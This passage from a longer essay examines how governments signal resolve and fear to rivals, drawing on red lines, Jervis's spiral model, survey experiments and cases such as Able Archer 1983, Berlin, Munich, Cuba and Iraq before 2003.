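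The figures support Altman's view that rivals often act instead of bargaining. They are weaker evidence about how well red lines deter, because they don't include the land grabs that red lines prevented. They also don't show how much an unclear border raises the risk, which would require knowing how many unclear borders saw no land grab. A third of land grabs did not target a grey area, so a clear border was evidently not enough to prevent those.

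Small seizures of territory seldom lead to war. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, lists 36 seizures of islands since 1918, of which only Argentina's occupation of the Falklands led to a war. In the previous hundred years, no third country had fired a shot to defend the victim of an island seizure. He concludes that a clear declared policy "is no panacea", and that a tripwire, a small force stationed on the disputed ground, often deters better. The rival cannot take the land without attacking the soldiers, so it can no longer seize the land and leave the other side to decide whether to fight.

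But a tripwire force can provoke the rival, and the government that sends it may not want to risk its soldiers for a minor island. According to a War on the Rocks article, adding forces beyond the initial deployment brings rapidly diminishing returns, and for deterrence to work, the aggressor must also believe a sustained conflict is possible.

*Dan Altman* (2026), the Dickey Center's notice of Altman's book *Taking Territory*, describes a change in how states conquer. Before 1945 they often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory, whereas today they more often seize a small area and then try to avoid a war.

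### Acheson's defence perimeter, January 1950

On 12 January 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described his country's defence perimeter in the Pacific at the National Press Club in Washington. It ran from the Aleutian Islands through Japan and the Ryukyu Islands to the Philippines, leaving out South Korea and Taiwan. If somebody attacked a country beyond the perimeter, Acheson said, its people would have to resist first and then rely on the United Nations. North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June that year.

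Acheson's Republican critics accused him of giving the communists a green light. The timing seems to fit, because Stalin had refused North Korea's requests to invade in 1949 and first signalled that he might help on 30 January 1950, less than three weeks after the speech. When he met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, that April, he agreed partly because he had information that the prevailing American mood was against interfering.

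Stalin had other reasons, though. The communists had won the Chinese civil war, and the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and signed an alliance with China in February 1950. The perimeter was not new either, since General MacArthur had described much the same line to a journalist in March 1949. American combat troops had left South Korea by that summer. The historian James Matray, who studied the Soviet and Chinese documents, argues that Acheson's speech had almost no effect on Stalin's decision and that Stalin still feared American intervention. This seems the better reading, because Stalin can have learned little from the speech when he could already see that the Americans had withdrawn their troops and let the Chinese Nationalists lose.

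The speech was also a poor guide to what the United States would do. Within days of the invasion, President Truman sent forces to defend South Korea and ordered the Seventh Fleet to protect Taiwan. Acheson had not been hiding a plan to fight for either. Truman and his advisers discovered how much they cared about South Korea only when they were about to lose it. Fearon's model assumes that a government knows its own reservation point and has to decide whether to reveal it, but in 1950 the American government did not know its own, so even an honest statement could have misled Stalin.

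### Chemical weapons in Syria, 2012 to 2013

President Obama set his red line on Syria on 20 August 2012, in answer to a reporter's question. He warned the Assad government and other forces on the ground that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would change his calculus. He did not specify how many weapons would cross the line or how he would respond.

Syrian forces then used small amounts of chemical weapons. In June 2013 the White House announced that they had used the nerve agent sarin several times, killing between 100 and 150 people, and Obama responded by promising more support for the opposition. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack struck the suburbs of Damascus, which the United States estimated killed 1,429 people. Obama prepared air strikes but decided to ask Congress first, and it became clear that he might lose the vote. Russia then proposed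 that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria agreed and declared about 1,300 tonnes, the last of which had left the country by June 2014.

Most commentators treat the episode as a failure. Zakaria, in *Trump's red lines mean nothing now*, recalls that it became an article of faith that the line was one of Obama's central errors in foreign policy, and quotes Marco Rubio, then a senator, on the "generational and reputational damage". Some critics blamed the episode for Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Gould-Davies, in *Putin Has No Red Lines*, uses the muted American response to argue more generally that red lines are almost never fixed, because governments change their minds about what they will accept.

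The opposite reading is based on the disarmament deal. A government that has just crossed a line does not yet know whether it will be punished, so for a few weeks the side that drew the line can offer not to strike in return for something valuable. Obama obtained far more this way than he had asked for in 2012. But Syria did not give up all its chemical weapons. Its forces used sarin again in April 2017, and President Trump responded with 59 cruise missiles.

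Obama's red line failed to deter Syria from using chemical weapons, partly because its vague wording let Syria begin with small attacks and watch what happened. The threat of strikes in September 2013 later persuaded Syria to give up most of those weapons, and it was more believable because American ships were already in position. It is much harder to show that Obama's handling of Syria led Russia to seize Crimea. Russia had a naval base there and had just lost a friendly government in Kyiv, so it had strong reasons to act whatever Obama had done.

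### Russia's demands and warnings since 2021

On 17 December 2021 Russia published two draft agreements, one for the United States and one for NATO. They would have barred Ukraine and any other country from joining NATO. They would also have removed the alliance's forces from countries that joined after May 1997, and American nuclear weapons from Europe. Russia had already gathered a large army near Ukraine. On 26 January 2022 the United States and NATO replied in writing, refusing to close the alliance to new members but offering talks on missiles and military exercises. Russia invaded on 24 February.

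Some people think the drafts sincerely stated Russia's fears and limits, and that Western governments should have taken them more seriously. Russia had objected to Ukrainian membership for years, and its leaders had good reason to say so before acting. Others think Russia wrote the demands for NATO to reject, since the alliance could hardly have abandoned the defence of its eastern members within weeks. Trager's argument about the scope of demands helps explain why the text alone cannot settle this, since a government that has already decided to fight loses nothing by asking for too much. A binding promise about Ukraine alone would have been a better test, but Western governments never offered one.

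Washington had also disclosed a limit on 8 December, when Biden said that sending American troops to defend Ukraine was not on the table. That let Russian planners disregard the response that would have hurt them most. Gould-Davies calls such declarations unforced concessions. But Biden wanted to avoid a war between nuclear powers, and a false threat to send troops might have led to one or made later threats less credible.

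Since the invasion, Russia has tried to deter Western governments from helping Ukraine with warnings. On the first day, President Putin warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences they had never experienced. Russian officials later warned against supplying long-range rockets, tanks and fighter aircraft, but Western governments eventually sent all three. In September 2022 Putin declared Kherson part of Russia, and six weeks later Ukrainian troops retook the city. Two years later he said that allowing Ukraine to fire Western long-range missiles deep into Russia would put NATO countries at war with it. When the United States allowed this in November 2024, Russia broadened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro.

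Gould-Davies concludes that Russia has no red lines, only options whose risks and benefits change from moment to moment. He also warns that a government whose rival worries about red lines will claim more and more of them. In *The Nation* (2024), Daniel DePetris objects that Russia does respond, though often elsewhere. American officials believed Russia had considered arming the Houthis in Yemen in retaliation for Washington's decision to let Ukraine fire American rockets at Russian territory near the border.

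An essay that Vandenbroeck reposted offers a third explanation, in which Washington used salami tactics itself, supplying weapons step by step without ever giving Russia a single dramatic act to respond to. According to the essay, this gradual approach helped prevent a major escalation, and its success has led critics to say that Washington could have moved faster.

Russia's restraint does not show whether its warnings were bluffs or each step was too small to be worth a response. Western governments took months to approve each new type of weapon, partly because they feared how Russia would react, so the warnings gained Russia time even though it did not enforce them. Nobody knows what Russia would have done if the weapons had all arrived at once.

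## Do governments notice that they frighten others?

When a government tells its rival "I am afraid of you", the rival learns something only if it had not already noticed the fear. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that rivals often have not. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he described a government that arms only to protect itself. It knows it means no harm and assumes others can see this. When a neighbour arms in reply, the government can think of no defensive reason, so it takes the new weapons as a sign of aggressive plans. It then arms further, and the neighbour, reasoning the same way, does too.

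One of Jervis's examples is John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state for most of the 1950s. Dulles said that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not need to be convinced of America's good intentions because he already knew that the United States was not an aggressor. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, recounts that Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Russian-speaking psychologist, visited the Soviet Union around the same time and found that the Russians' distorted picture of Americans was curiously similar to the American picture of them.

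The mistake matters because it changes what a government infers from its rival's weapons. Suppose government A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival, B, is aggressive and an 80 per cent chance that B only wants to be safe. A then sees B arming.

| | A assumes B sees it as harmless | A realizes that it frightens B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an aggressive B would arm | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
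| Chance that a peaceful B would arm | 10 per cent | 60 per cent |
| A's estimate, after B arms, that B is aggressive | 69 per cent | 27 per cent |

B could therefore benefit a lot from persuading A that A's forces look threatening to B. A can partly check this by looking at where its forces are and what they could do, but it can't check in the same way whether B is peaceful.

But an aggressive B would gain from the same argument. Jervis contrasted his account of fear, the spiral model, with a deterrence model in which the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness. Such a rival knows that nobody plans to attack it, and complains of encirclement because the complaint is useful. If you show that you understand its fears, it learns that you will make excuses for what it does next. In the 1930s many people in Britain thought Germany had fair grievances about the Treaty of Versailles,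 and Hitler exploited their sympathy.

The two models lead to opposite advice, much as the games of fear and greed do. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it, but that an insecure state is a harder problem because whatever strengthens deterrence also makes that state more insecure. The international relations scholars Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler use the term "security dilemma sensibility" for the ability to understand the part that fear may play in a rival's behaviour, including fear of oneself (APLN, *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*).

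Governments that understand each other's fears can still have reasons to compete. Jervis thought that an arms race could start even between governments that judged each other correctly, because a government that is peaceful now may not stay so. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, goes further, arguing that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always compete because of it. If Rosato is right, a government could accept that its rival's fear is sincere and still do little about it.

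### Asking people to see the other side

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) used matching survey experiments in China and the United States to test whether it helps to ask people to think about how their own country looks to the other side. Both publics showed the kind of thinking that Jervis described, and the Chinese respondents showed more of it. Prompting people to take the other side's perspective changed the policies they favoured, but often towards escalation.

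After seeing the same action by the other country, some respondents who took its perspective wanted a milder response and others a harsher one, depending on what they already believed. The exercise backfired among people who saw a threat to their own country's identity or goals. For example, an American who already thinks that China wants to push the United States out of Asia may come away from trying hard to imagine Beijing's view with a more vivid idea of that plan. This implies that the exercise softens people who were not sure that the rival's aims conflicted with theirs, and a government usually has less need to win those people over.

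Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, reached a similarly discouraging result. They ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted some respondents to consider factors that scholars expect to calm such fears: trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. Another prompt described how the security dilemma works in both directions. None of the prompts easily reduced respondents' sense of threat. The last one resembles a government telling a rival's public "we fear you as you fear us", although a researcher's prompt is milder than a speech by a foreign leader.

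The subject also seems to matter. Don Casler and Dylan Groves asked Americans to take the perspective of the leader of India or China, then asked whether the United States should accept treaty limits on carbon emissions or tactical nuclear weapons. According to the Journal of Politics blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, the prompt mainly changed the views of independents and moderate Republicans. Respondents were judging a joint treaty, not reacting to a rival's military move.

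Skill at seeing another person's viewpoint is evidently not enough. Abbe describes an experiment in which students moved objects around a grid on the instructions of a partner who could not see all the objects. In 24 per cent of trials, American students failed to allow fully for what the partner could see, while Chinese students almost never failed. Yet Chinese respondents showed more security-dilemma thinking in the survey experiments. The gap in the grid experiment may depend on the task, since a similar experiment found much the same biases in British and Taiwanese adults.

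People may also try to understand what others fear and get it wrong. Landau-Wells surveyed 839 Americans about either climate change or illegal immigration in *Effort versus accuracy* (2024). Half rated nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury or lost money, as reasons the issue felt dangerous to them. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people gave, and compared the results with 500 sets of random answers.

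Guessers did better than chance if they thought the issue was about as dangerous as the worried people thought it was. Those who did not think it dangerous did worse than chance, but their wrong answers were closer to the truth than random wrong answers, which suggests that they were trying but misunderstood the worried people. Sharing the belief in danger mattered more than sharing a party or ideology. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first did not help.

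This is a strong reason to think that disclosure can give a government new information. A government that thinks its own missiles are harmless is in the position of the guessers who saw no danger, and it may misjudge its rival's fear even if it honestly tries to imagine it. It would do better to be told. Unlike governments, though, Landau-Wells's participants had no rival and no reason to suspect a lie.

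### Reading signals through old beliefs

Costly signals, meaning acts that require a sacrifice from the sender, are supposed to overcome such suspicion. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, questioned whether people all interpret these signals the same way. They ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. People who had needed the least reassurance revised their view of Iran most. Those who distrusted Iran tended to discount the same concessions, so the signals drove opinion further apart.

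The political scientist Kai Quek ran three experiments in which some players had good reason to stand firm and could spend money to show it. Those players did spend more, but the other players did not give way as the spenders had expected, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. A government that makes a sacrifice to prove a point may therefore misjudge how others see the act, just as a government that buys weapons may.

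There is also some evidence from real states. The technology for making nuclear fuel can also make bombs, so other governments have to guess what a country wants it for. Fuhrmann (2015), in the conference paper *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, examined which countries with a plant that could produce bomb material became targets in military disputes. Joining a non-proliferation treaty, investing heavily in nuclear power, and openly saying that the country wanted a bomb made no measurable difference. Countries led by former rebels were significantly more likely to be targets. Fuhrmann takes this to mean that governments judge intentions by who the leader is. But being a target in a dispute is an indirect measure of what others believe, and former rebels may also provoke more disputes.

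### Are leaders any better at this?

Most of these experiments used ordinary citizens, who do not receive intelligence briefings or decide on war. In 2022, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and the public, and found that political scientists overstate how much the two groups differ. Members of the Israeli parliament, for example, responded to costly signals much as the public did. Their responses varied with their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their experience.

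Leaders also work in groups, which may make things worse. In a large experiment that Kertzer ran with Carly Wayne and others, small groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed it less when new information arrived. Power may also affect how leaders see threats. *The Damocles Delusion* reports survey experiments in which people in China and the United States imagined leading a country whose neighbour was acquiring dangerous weapons. Those assigned a powerful country saw the neighbour as more threatening than those assigned a weaker one did. If leaders react the same way, the countries that frighten others most are also quick to feel threatened.

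None of this shows how a particular president would react to learning that a rival was afraid. Showing that requires a case with a surviving record of the leader's own words.

### The war scare of 1983

In May 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It named the operation RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers in Western capitals had to watch for signs such as lights on late in defence ministries, blood drives, and unusual movements by senior officials.

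Oleg Gordievsky, one of the officers who received these orders, worked at the Soviet embassy in London from 1982 and had been spying for Britain since 1974. He later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported suspicious details anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and these reports gave Moscow more grounds for alarm.

Soviet-American relations grew much worse during 1983. In March President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a plan for defences against nuclear missiles. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. NATO was about to place Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet leaders thought could reach Moscow within minutes. From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the steps for releasing nuclear weapons.

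Soviet forces raised their readiness and suspended flights throughout the exercise, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. He did not know what the KGB had been telling its officers, but Gordievsky did and told the British, who passed his reports to Washington without naming him.

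American analysts doubted that the Soviet fear was real. In December 1983 the CIA judged that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'" and did not expect a military confrontation soon, according to documents posted by the National Security Archive at George Washington University. The analysts had good reason for suspicion, because Soviet leaders wanted Western Europeans to refuse the Pershing missiles, and talk of war helped the campaign against deployment. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, also suspected that the Soviet alarm was partly for effect.

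Reagan took it more seriously. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them that nobody intended to attack, "without being in any way soft on them". In his memoirs he recalled being surprised to learn that many people at the top of the Soviet hierarchy were "genuinely afraid of America". He had always felt that America's deeds must have made its good intentions clear to anyone, which is almost exactly the assumption Jervis had described.

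On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a televised speech about the Soviet Union in a milder tone than before. He called for talks, said that dislike of each other's systems was no reason to avoid them, and imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and finding how much they had in common. He also said that the United States had not tried to dominate the world when it alone had nuclear weapons. Even in a speech meant to reassure, he expected Soviet listeners to see the American record as he did.

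It is hard to say how much of this the spy caused. The diary entry predates Gordievsky's early 1984 reports about the scare. Reagan had also just seen a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which depressed him, and sat through a briefing on American war plans. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on his staff who worked on the speech, has said the administration was already planning a friendlier approach before Able Archer. Gordievsky's reports probably strengthened a view Reagan had begun to form, which fits the finding that people accept reassuring evidence most readily when they already lean that way.

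The speech did little to calm Moscow at first. Two days later, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, attacked American policy in a harsh speech, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, asked for deeds instead of words. The two governments did not resume formal arms talks until March 1985, and the KGB continued RYAN until 1991.

### Why believe a spy?

Soviet leaders had let American officials see their alarm. In June 1983 Andropov met Averell Harriman, a former US ambassador to Moscow, and repeatedly mentioned the danger of nuclear war. Harriman came away thinking that Andropov truly feared a war through miscalculation. But an aggressor, or a government trying to stop a missile deployment, might have said the same.

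Gordievsky's reports were different because Moscow had not meant Washington to see them. A stolen order is better evidence of fear than a statement to an ambassador, because a government that wants to seem frightened has little reason to spend years secretly making its own officers count lit windows. The evidence was still limited. Intelligence services watch for attacks they think unlikely, and the orders came from KGB headquarters, so they could not show what the rest of the leadership believed. Washington also had to trust reports from a source it could not identify, passed on by an ally that wanted a calmer American tone.

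A government cannot easily copy this on purpose, because a rival that suspects it was meant to find secret orders will trust them no more than it would a speech. But the government can make its private warnings match what the rival's spies are likely to find.

### How dangerous was it?

In January 1989, shortly before he retired, Perroots sent senior intelligence officials a letter complaining that nobody had dealt with the scare properly. The letter led to a full investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"*. In *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the board concluded that in 1983 the United States may have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". One of its authors said the board had found a "genuine belief" among Soviet leaders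 that the Americans were planning a nuclear first strike. The report stayed secret until the National Security Archive (2015) won its release after a 12-year effort.

The historian Simon Miles disputes this in a 2020 article, *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Using the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries, he argues that the near-war is a myth, because RYAN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and Soviet-bloc observers followed Able Archer calmly.

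Neither side has the records that would settle the matter, because the most important Soviet files remain closed. The board read hundreds of American documents, and its more than 75 interviews were with American and British officials. Miles's sources are closer to the Soviet military, but what East Europeans wrote about the exercise may not show what a few Kremlin leaders thought of it. Miles has the better evidence about the exercise, and the board's account of a Soviet Union close to striking first rests largely on inference from military movements.

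Soviet leaders could have recognized Able Archer as an exercise and still believed that the United States might one day attack. The CIA may have been right that Moscow expected no war that winter, but wrong to treat Soviet talk of danger as mostly for show. Reagan's discovery was about the longer-lasting fear, so it does not depend on how close the two sides came to war during the five-day exercise.

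## What happened when governments told rivals what they feared?

Reagan learned of Soviet fear partly from a spy, and one president's diary is not enough to establish how governments usually treat what their rivals tell them. A few political scientists have studied large collections of documents to find out which messages changed officials' minds. Most of the messages they counted were threats, demands and assurances, so their results are only indirect evidence of how a rival would hear an admission of fear. The best evidence on that comes from particular cases, such as Munich in 1938, Cuba in 1962 and Iraq before 2003.

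### Threats over Berlin, 1958 to 1963

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to withdraw from West Berlin, which lay more than 100 miles inside East Germany. He dropped the ultimatum and later issued another. In 1961 East Germany built the Berlin Wall, and Soviet and American tanks faced each other 100 yards apart. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) uses more than 18,000 declassified documents from these years to compare how Soviet actions, public statements and private statements affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve.

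Katagiri and Min detail their method in a preprint. They split the documents into passages of about 300 words, read some 1,900 of them themselves, and marked those that expressed or perceived a Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. They then trained a statistical model to classify the rest. From newspaper reports they identified 91 hostile events, mostly the stopping of military convoys. Finally, they estimated how much one more threat or hostile act added to the number of White House documents expressing concern about Soviet resolve, which averaged about 2.5 a week.

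| Type of signal | Source | Extra White House documents in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | *New York Times* reports | 0.29 to 0.37 |
| Private threat by a senior official | State Department cables | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Public threat by a senior official | Translated broadcasts and press releases | 0.04 to 0.07, too small to tell from zero |

One extra worried document went with about three hostile acts, or with between five and eight private threats. Public threats had little effect, although many scholars had expected them to count for more than private ones because a leader who goes back on a public threat can lose face at home. Katagiri and Min think this is because leaders make so many public statements, to so many audiences, that foreign officials struggle to pick out the ones meant for them. American monitors, for example, recorded more than 10,700 Soviet items about Berlin.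 In October 1961 Kennedy welcomed a private correspondence with Khrushchev because they could write messages "directed only to each other".

Rivals can misread public acts. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert to show resolve. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

Private messages may seem clearer partly because of how Katagiri and Min collected them. The cables contain American diplomats' summaries of conversations, which leave out much of what seemed unimportant, while the monitors translated public statements in bulk. Katagiri and Min also matched signals to White House documents by week, so an event that prompted both a Soviet threat and American worry could make the threat look more influential than it was. Their ranking also concerns threats, and an admission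 of fear might work better or worse in private, though the problem of many audiences would still apply.

### How British officials judged other powers

Katagiri and Min studied one crisis, while Trager (2017), in *How Perceptions of Intentions Form*, covered 1855 to July 1914, including long quiet periods. He used the Confidential Print, a collection of papers that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet and the monarch. He recorded every inference that British officials drew in those years about the security plans of Austria-Hungary, France, Germany and Russia. Each entry pairs an inference with its cause (*The Inference Dataset*, 2017). If an official inferred from one speech that France would fight and Russia would not, Trager counted two inferences.

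Trager (2016) reports in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* that about half of all the inferences came from diplomatic encounters, and far fewer from military matters such as weapons programmes or the balance of power. This is compatible with the Berlin results. A single hostile act influenced the White House more than a single private threat, but hostile acts are rare, and officials hear from foreign diplomats almost every day.

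Trager's book also deals with governments that admit a fear to one power because they expect war with another. Such a government may offer the listener an alliance on terms that favor the listener. The listener has reason to believe the fear is real, since a government that felt safe would not invite others to take advantage of it. But admitting the fear also lets the listener demand even better terms.

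Maddux, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Roundtable XI-16*, praised the book's data but noted gaps in the archives. Anne Sartori notes that Foreign Office staff are more likely to write about what they hear through diplomatic channels, while soldiers write about armies, so the data probably overstate diplomacy's share for the government as a whole. Officials also write to persuade their superiors, and may not know exactly why they believe something. Todd Hall adds that nobody can count the signals officials failed to notice. He also doubts that the results hold for rivals who do not share the rules and habits of Europe's old diplomatic corps.

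### When talking helps and when it buys time

Lindley (2006), in *Promoting Peace with Information*, studied whether international security bodies keep the peace by making information available. His earliest case is the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers began to meet regularly after Napoleon's defeat. Lindley argues that these meetings helped the powers bargain by making their positions clearer to one another.

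Lindley's modern cases include United Nations missions in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia. Monitors in buffer zones found it surprisingly hard to tell the two sides anything new, perhaps because opposing armies already watch each other closely. Missions that helped rebuild countries had more success when they refuted dangerous rumours. He concluded that transparency "falls short of being an elixir of peace", according to the University of Notre Dame's *Political scientist writes new book on information as a tool for peace*.

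Once a war has begun, even agreeing to talk can make a government look eager to negotiate, which may encourage its enemy to fight harder and discourage its own people. In *Words of War*, Min (2025) found 189 attempts at negotiation in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Only 49 of them, about a quarter, led directly to the end of the fighting. Before 1945, when outsiders put less pressure on warring states to negotiate, the risk of looking eager made talks less common. They became more frequent once one side was clearly winning, and then usually ended the war quickly.

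After 1945 outside governments and institutions pressed for talks much more often. A government could attend without seeming weak, because it appeared to be giving way to international opinion. But this also made it easier to negotiate with no intention of agreeing. Min argues that governments do this to shift blame for the war or to gain time for their armies. In the Falklands War of 1982, American and UN officials tried to mediate while British forces crossed the Atlantic. When Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, two weeks of diplomacy led by Britain and the United States gave both sides time to strengthen themselves for further fighting.

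On average, after talks failed, the fighting shifted in favour of the country that had been the target of the war. Min takes this as evidence that a pause has military effects. The shift does not show that the talks were dishonest from the start, since sincere negotiations that break down also give both armies time to recover. To establish what governments intended, Min relies on case histories. A government that tells an enemy it needs peace should still consider what the enemy could do during the weeks of talks.

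### Munich, 1938

In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia where most of the country's three million German speakers lived. France had a treaty obligation to defend Czechoslovakia, and Britain would probably have had to support France. Both governments feared another great war and did little to hide it.

On 15 September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to Germany and told Hitler that he personally did not object to the Sudeten Germans leaving Czechoslovakia. His cabinet and the French government then agreed, and Britain and France pressed the Czechs to accept. When Chamberlain returned to Germany on 22 September to report success, Hitler said this was no longer enough and demanded that German troops occupy the area within days. On 27 September Chamberlain said on the radio, where German officials could also hear him, that it was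 horrible that the British were digging trenches because of "a quarrel in a far-away country". At Munich two days later, Britain, France and Italy agreed that German troops could move in from 1 October. The following March, Hitler occupied Prague.

Chamberlain had revealed how much he would give up to avoid war, and Hitler demanded more, as Fearon's model predicts. Trager (2017), in *How Germany Weighed British Resolve in 1938–1939*, examined how German leaders read British threats, offers and assurances in these months. He uses the episode to illustrate his point that offering a compromise can invite larger demands. As Sartori points out in the roundtable, Trager relies partly on the larger demands that followed, which are indirect evidence of what German leaders believed. Hitler gave more direct evidence in August 1939, shortly before he attacked Poland, when he told his generals that their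 enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich. But he was trying to reassure nervous generals, so he had reason to exaggerate.

Hitler's aims predated the disclosure. On 30 May 1938, months before Chamberlain's first visit, he signed a directive stating his decision to destroy Czechoslovakia by force. German officers could also judge the state of British air defences for themselves, so he did not need Chamberlain to tell him that Britain was badly prepared. He changed course after Britain took a firmer line. On 27 September a British envoy warned him that Britain would fight if France did, and the Royal Navy mobilized. The next day he agreed to a conference, although Mussolini's request for a delay may have mattered as much as British pressure.

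The damage was clearer a year later, when Hitler attacked Poland despite Britain's public promise in March 1939 to support it. He apparently expected the British to back down again.

### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. American ships then stopped further weapons from reaching the island while Kennedy considered an air strike and an invasion. Soviet officials said their weapons were there to defend Cuba, where the United States had sponsored a failed invasion the year before.

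On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long private letter. He wrote that if the United States promised not to invade, the need for Soviet military specialists in Cuba would disappear. He also described the danger of war, comparing the crisis to a knot that both men were pulling tighter. The next day Radio Moscow broadcast another letter, which also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey.

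Kennedy thought most people would see this as a fair trade, but accepting it in public would have shown Turkey and the other NATO allies that he would bargain away their protection. So he publicly accepted the offer in the private letter and did not mention the Jupiters. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months, provided Moscow kept the promise secret. According to Dobrynin, Robert Kennedy also said that some American generals were eager to fight. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles, and the Jupiters were gone by the following April.

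Kennedy and Khrushchev had more than one issue to bargain over, which made it easier to say honestly which mattered most. Trager argues in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010) that a government makes its claim on one issue more believable by admitting that another is not worth a war. At their 1961 meeting in Vienna, Kennedy tried to convince Khrushchev that he would not give way over Berlin by telling him, "We are not now talking about Laos."

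In Trager's example, a government values peace at 50 if it gets everything it wants, and war at 20. Losing an issue it cares about lowers the value of peace by 35, and losing one it cares little about lowers it by 5. Its rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it cares about either issue. Suppose the government cares about only one of them.

| What the government says | What the rival does | What the government gets |
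|---|---|---|
| "Only this issue matters" | Concedes that issue and keeps the other | 45 |
| "Both issues matter" | Concedes both 64 per cent of the time, otherwise concedes nothing | 50 or a war worth 20, about 39 on average |

The rival can believe the government because the government does better by telling the truth. When the government names an issue, the rival goes from thinking there is a 60 per cent chance it would fight over that issue to being certain it would. Kennedy made a similar admission when he secretly promised to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. He could give up the Jupiters, which were already out of date, but he could not accept missiles in Cuba.

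American military strength is another explanation for the outcome, since the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and overwhelming forces near Cuba. Soviet records indicate that Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw when he learned of Robert Kennedy's secret promise, so the promise may have made the retreat easier without causing it. Khrushchev's stated fear for Cuba had more effect, because Kennedy's public reply on 27 October contained the pledge he had asked for, on condition that the missiles were removed under inspection. Once a settlement was within reach, neither leader treated the other's fear of war as a reason to demand more.

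### Iraq before 2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq handed over some of them and secretly destroyed most of the rest that summer, so it could not later prove they were gone. It also lied about past programmes, including work on biological weapons that it admitted only in 1995. UN inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return for four years.

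Saddam Hussein fought Iran from 1980 to 1988 and used chemical weapons against its soldiers. In 2004, after his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, also concluded that Iran was his main concern. Inspectors reported to the UN Security Council, so any proof that reassured Washington would also have reached Tehran.

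Suppose Saddam thought that openness about Iraq's weapons would lower the chance of an American invasion by 5 percentage points and raise the chance of an Iranian attack by 10. If he expected the two wars to be equally disastrous, he was better off keeping both countries uncertain. If openness would instead have lowered the chance of an American invasion by 40 points, as it might have seemed in late 2002, he should have been open. He did readmit the inspectors that November, and in December Iraq declared that it had no banned weapons. The declaration was true on the main point, but the American government did not believe it and invaded in March 2003.

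A private message would not have solved this problem. Saddam might have told American diplomats that his weapons were gone, but after his earlier lies they would have wanted proof, and the proof would have been hard to keep from Iran. *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager 2015) shows that a third government's presence can also make messages more believable. A promise to defend an ally may embolden it to take risks, so a government that was unwilling to fight would hesitate to make the promise. In that model the effect on the third government makes the speaker honest, whereas Iran's presence gave Saddam a reason to keep quiet about his weapons.

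Some scholars doubt that Saddam was deliberately bluffing. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi records, stresses how difficult it was to cooperate after years of deception. Each new admission exposed an old lie, and officials who had hidden material feared punishment for revealing it. Saddam also had reason to doubt that honesty would be rewarded, since American law had made his removal official policy in 1998 and Washington might want him gone whatever the inspectors found. Fear of Iran explains part of his behaviour, but probably not all of it.

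| | Munich, 1938 | Cuba, 1962 | Iraq, before 2003 |
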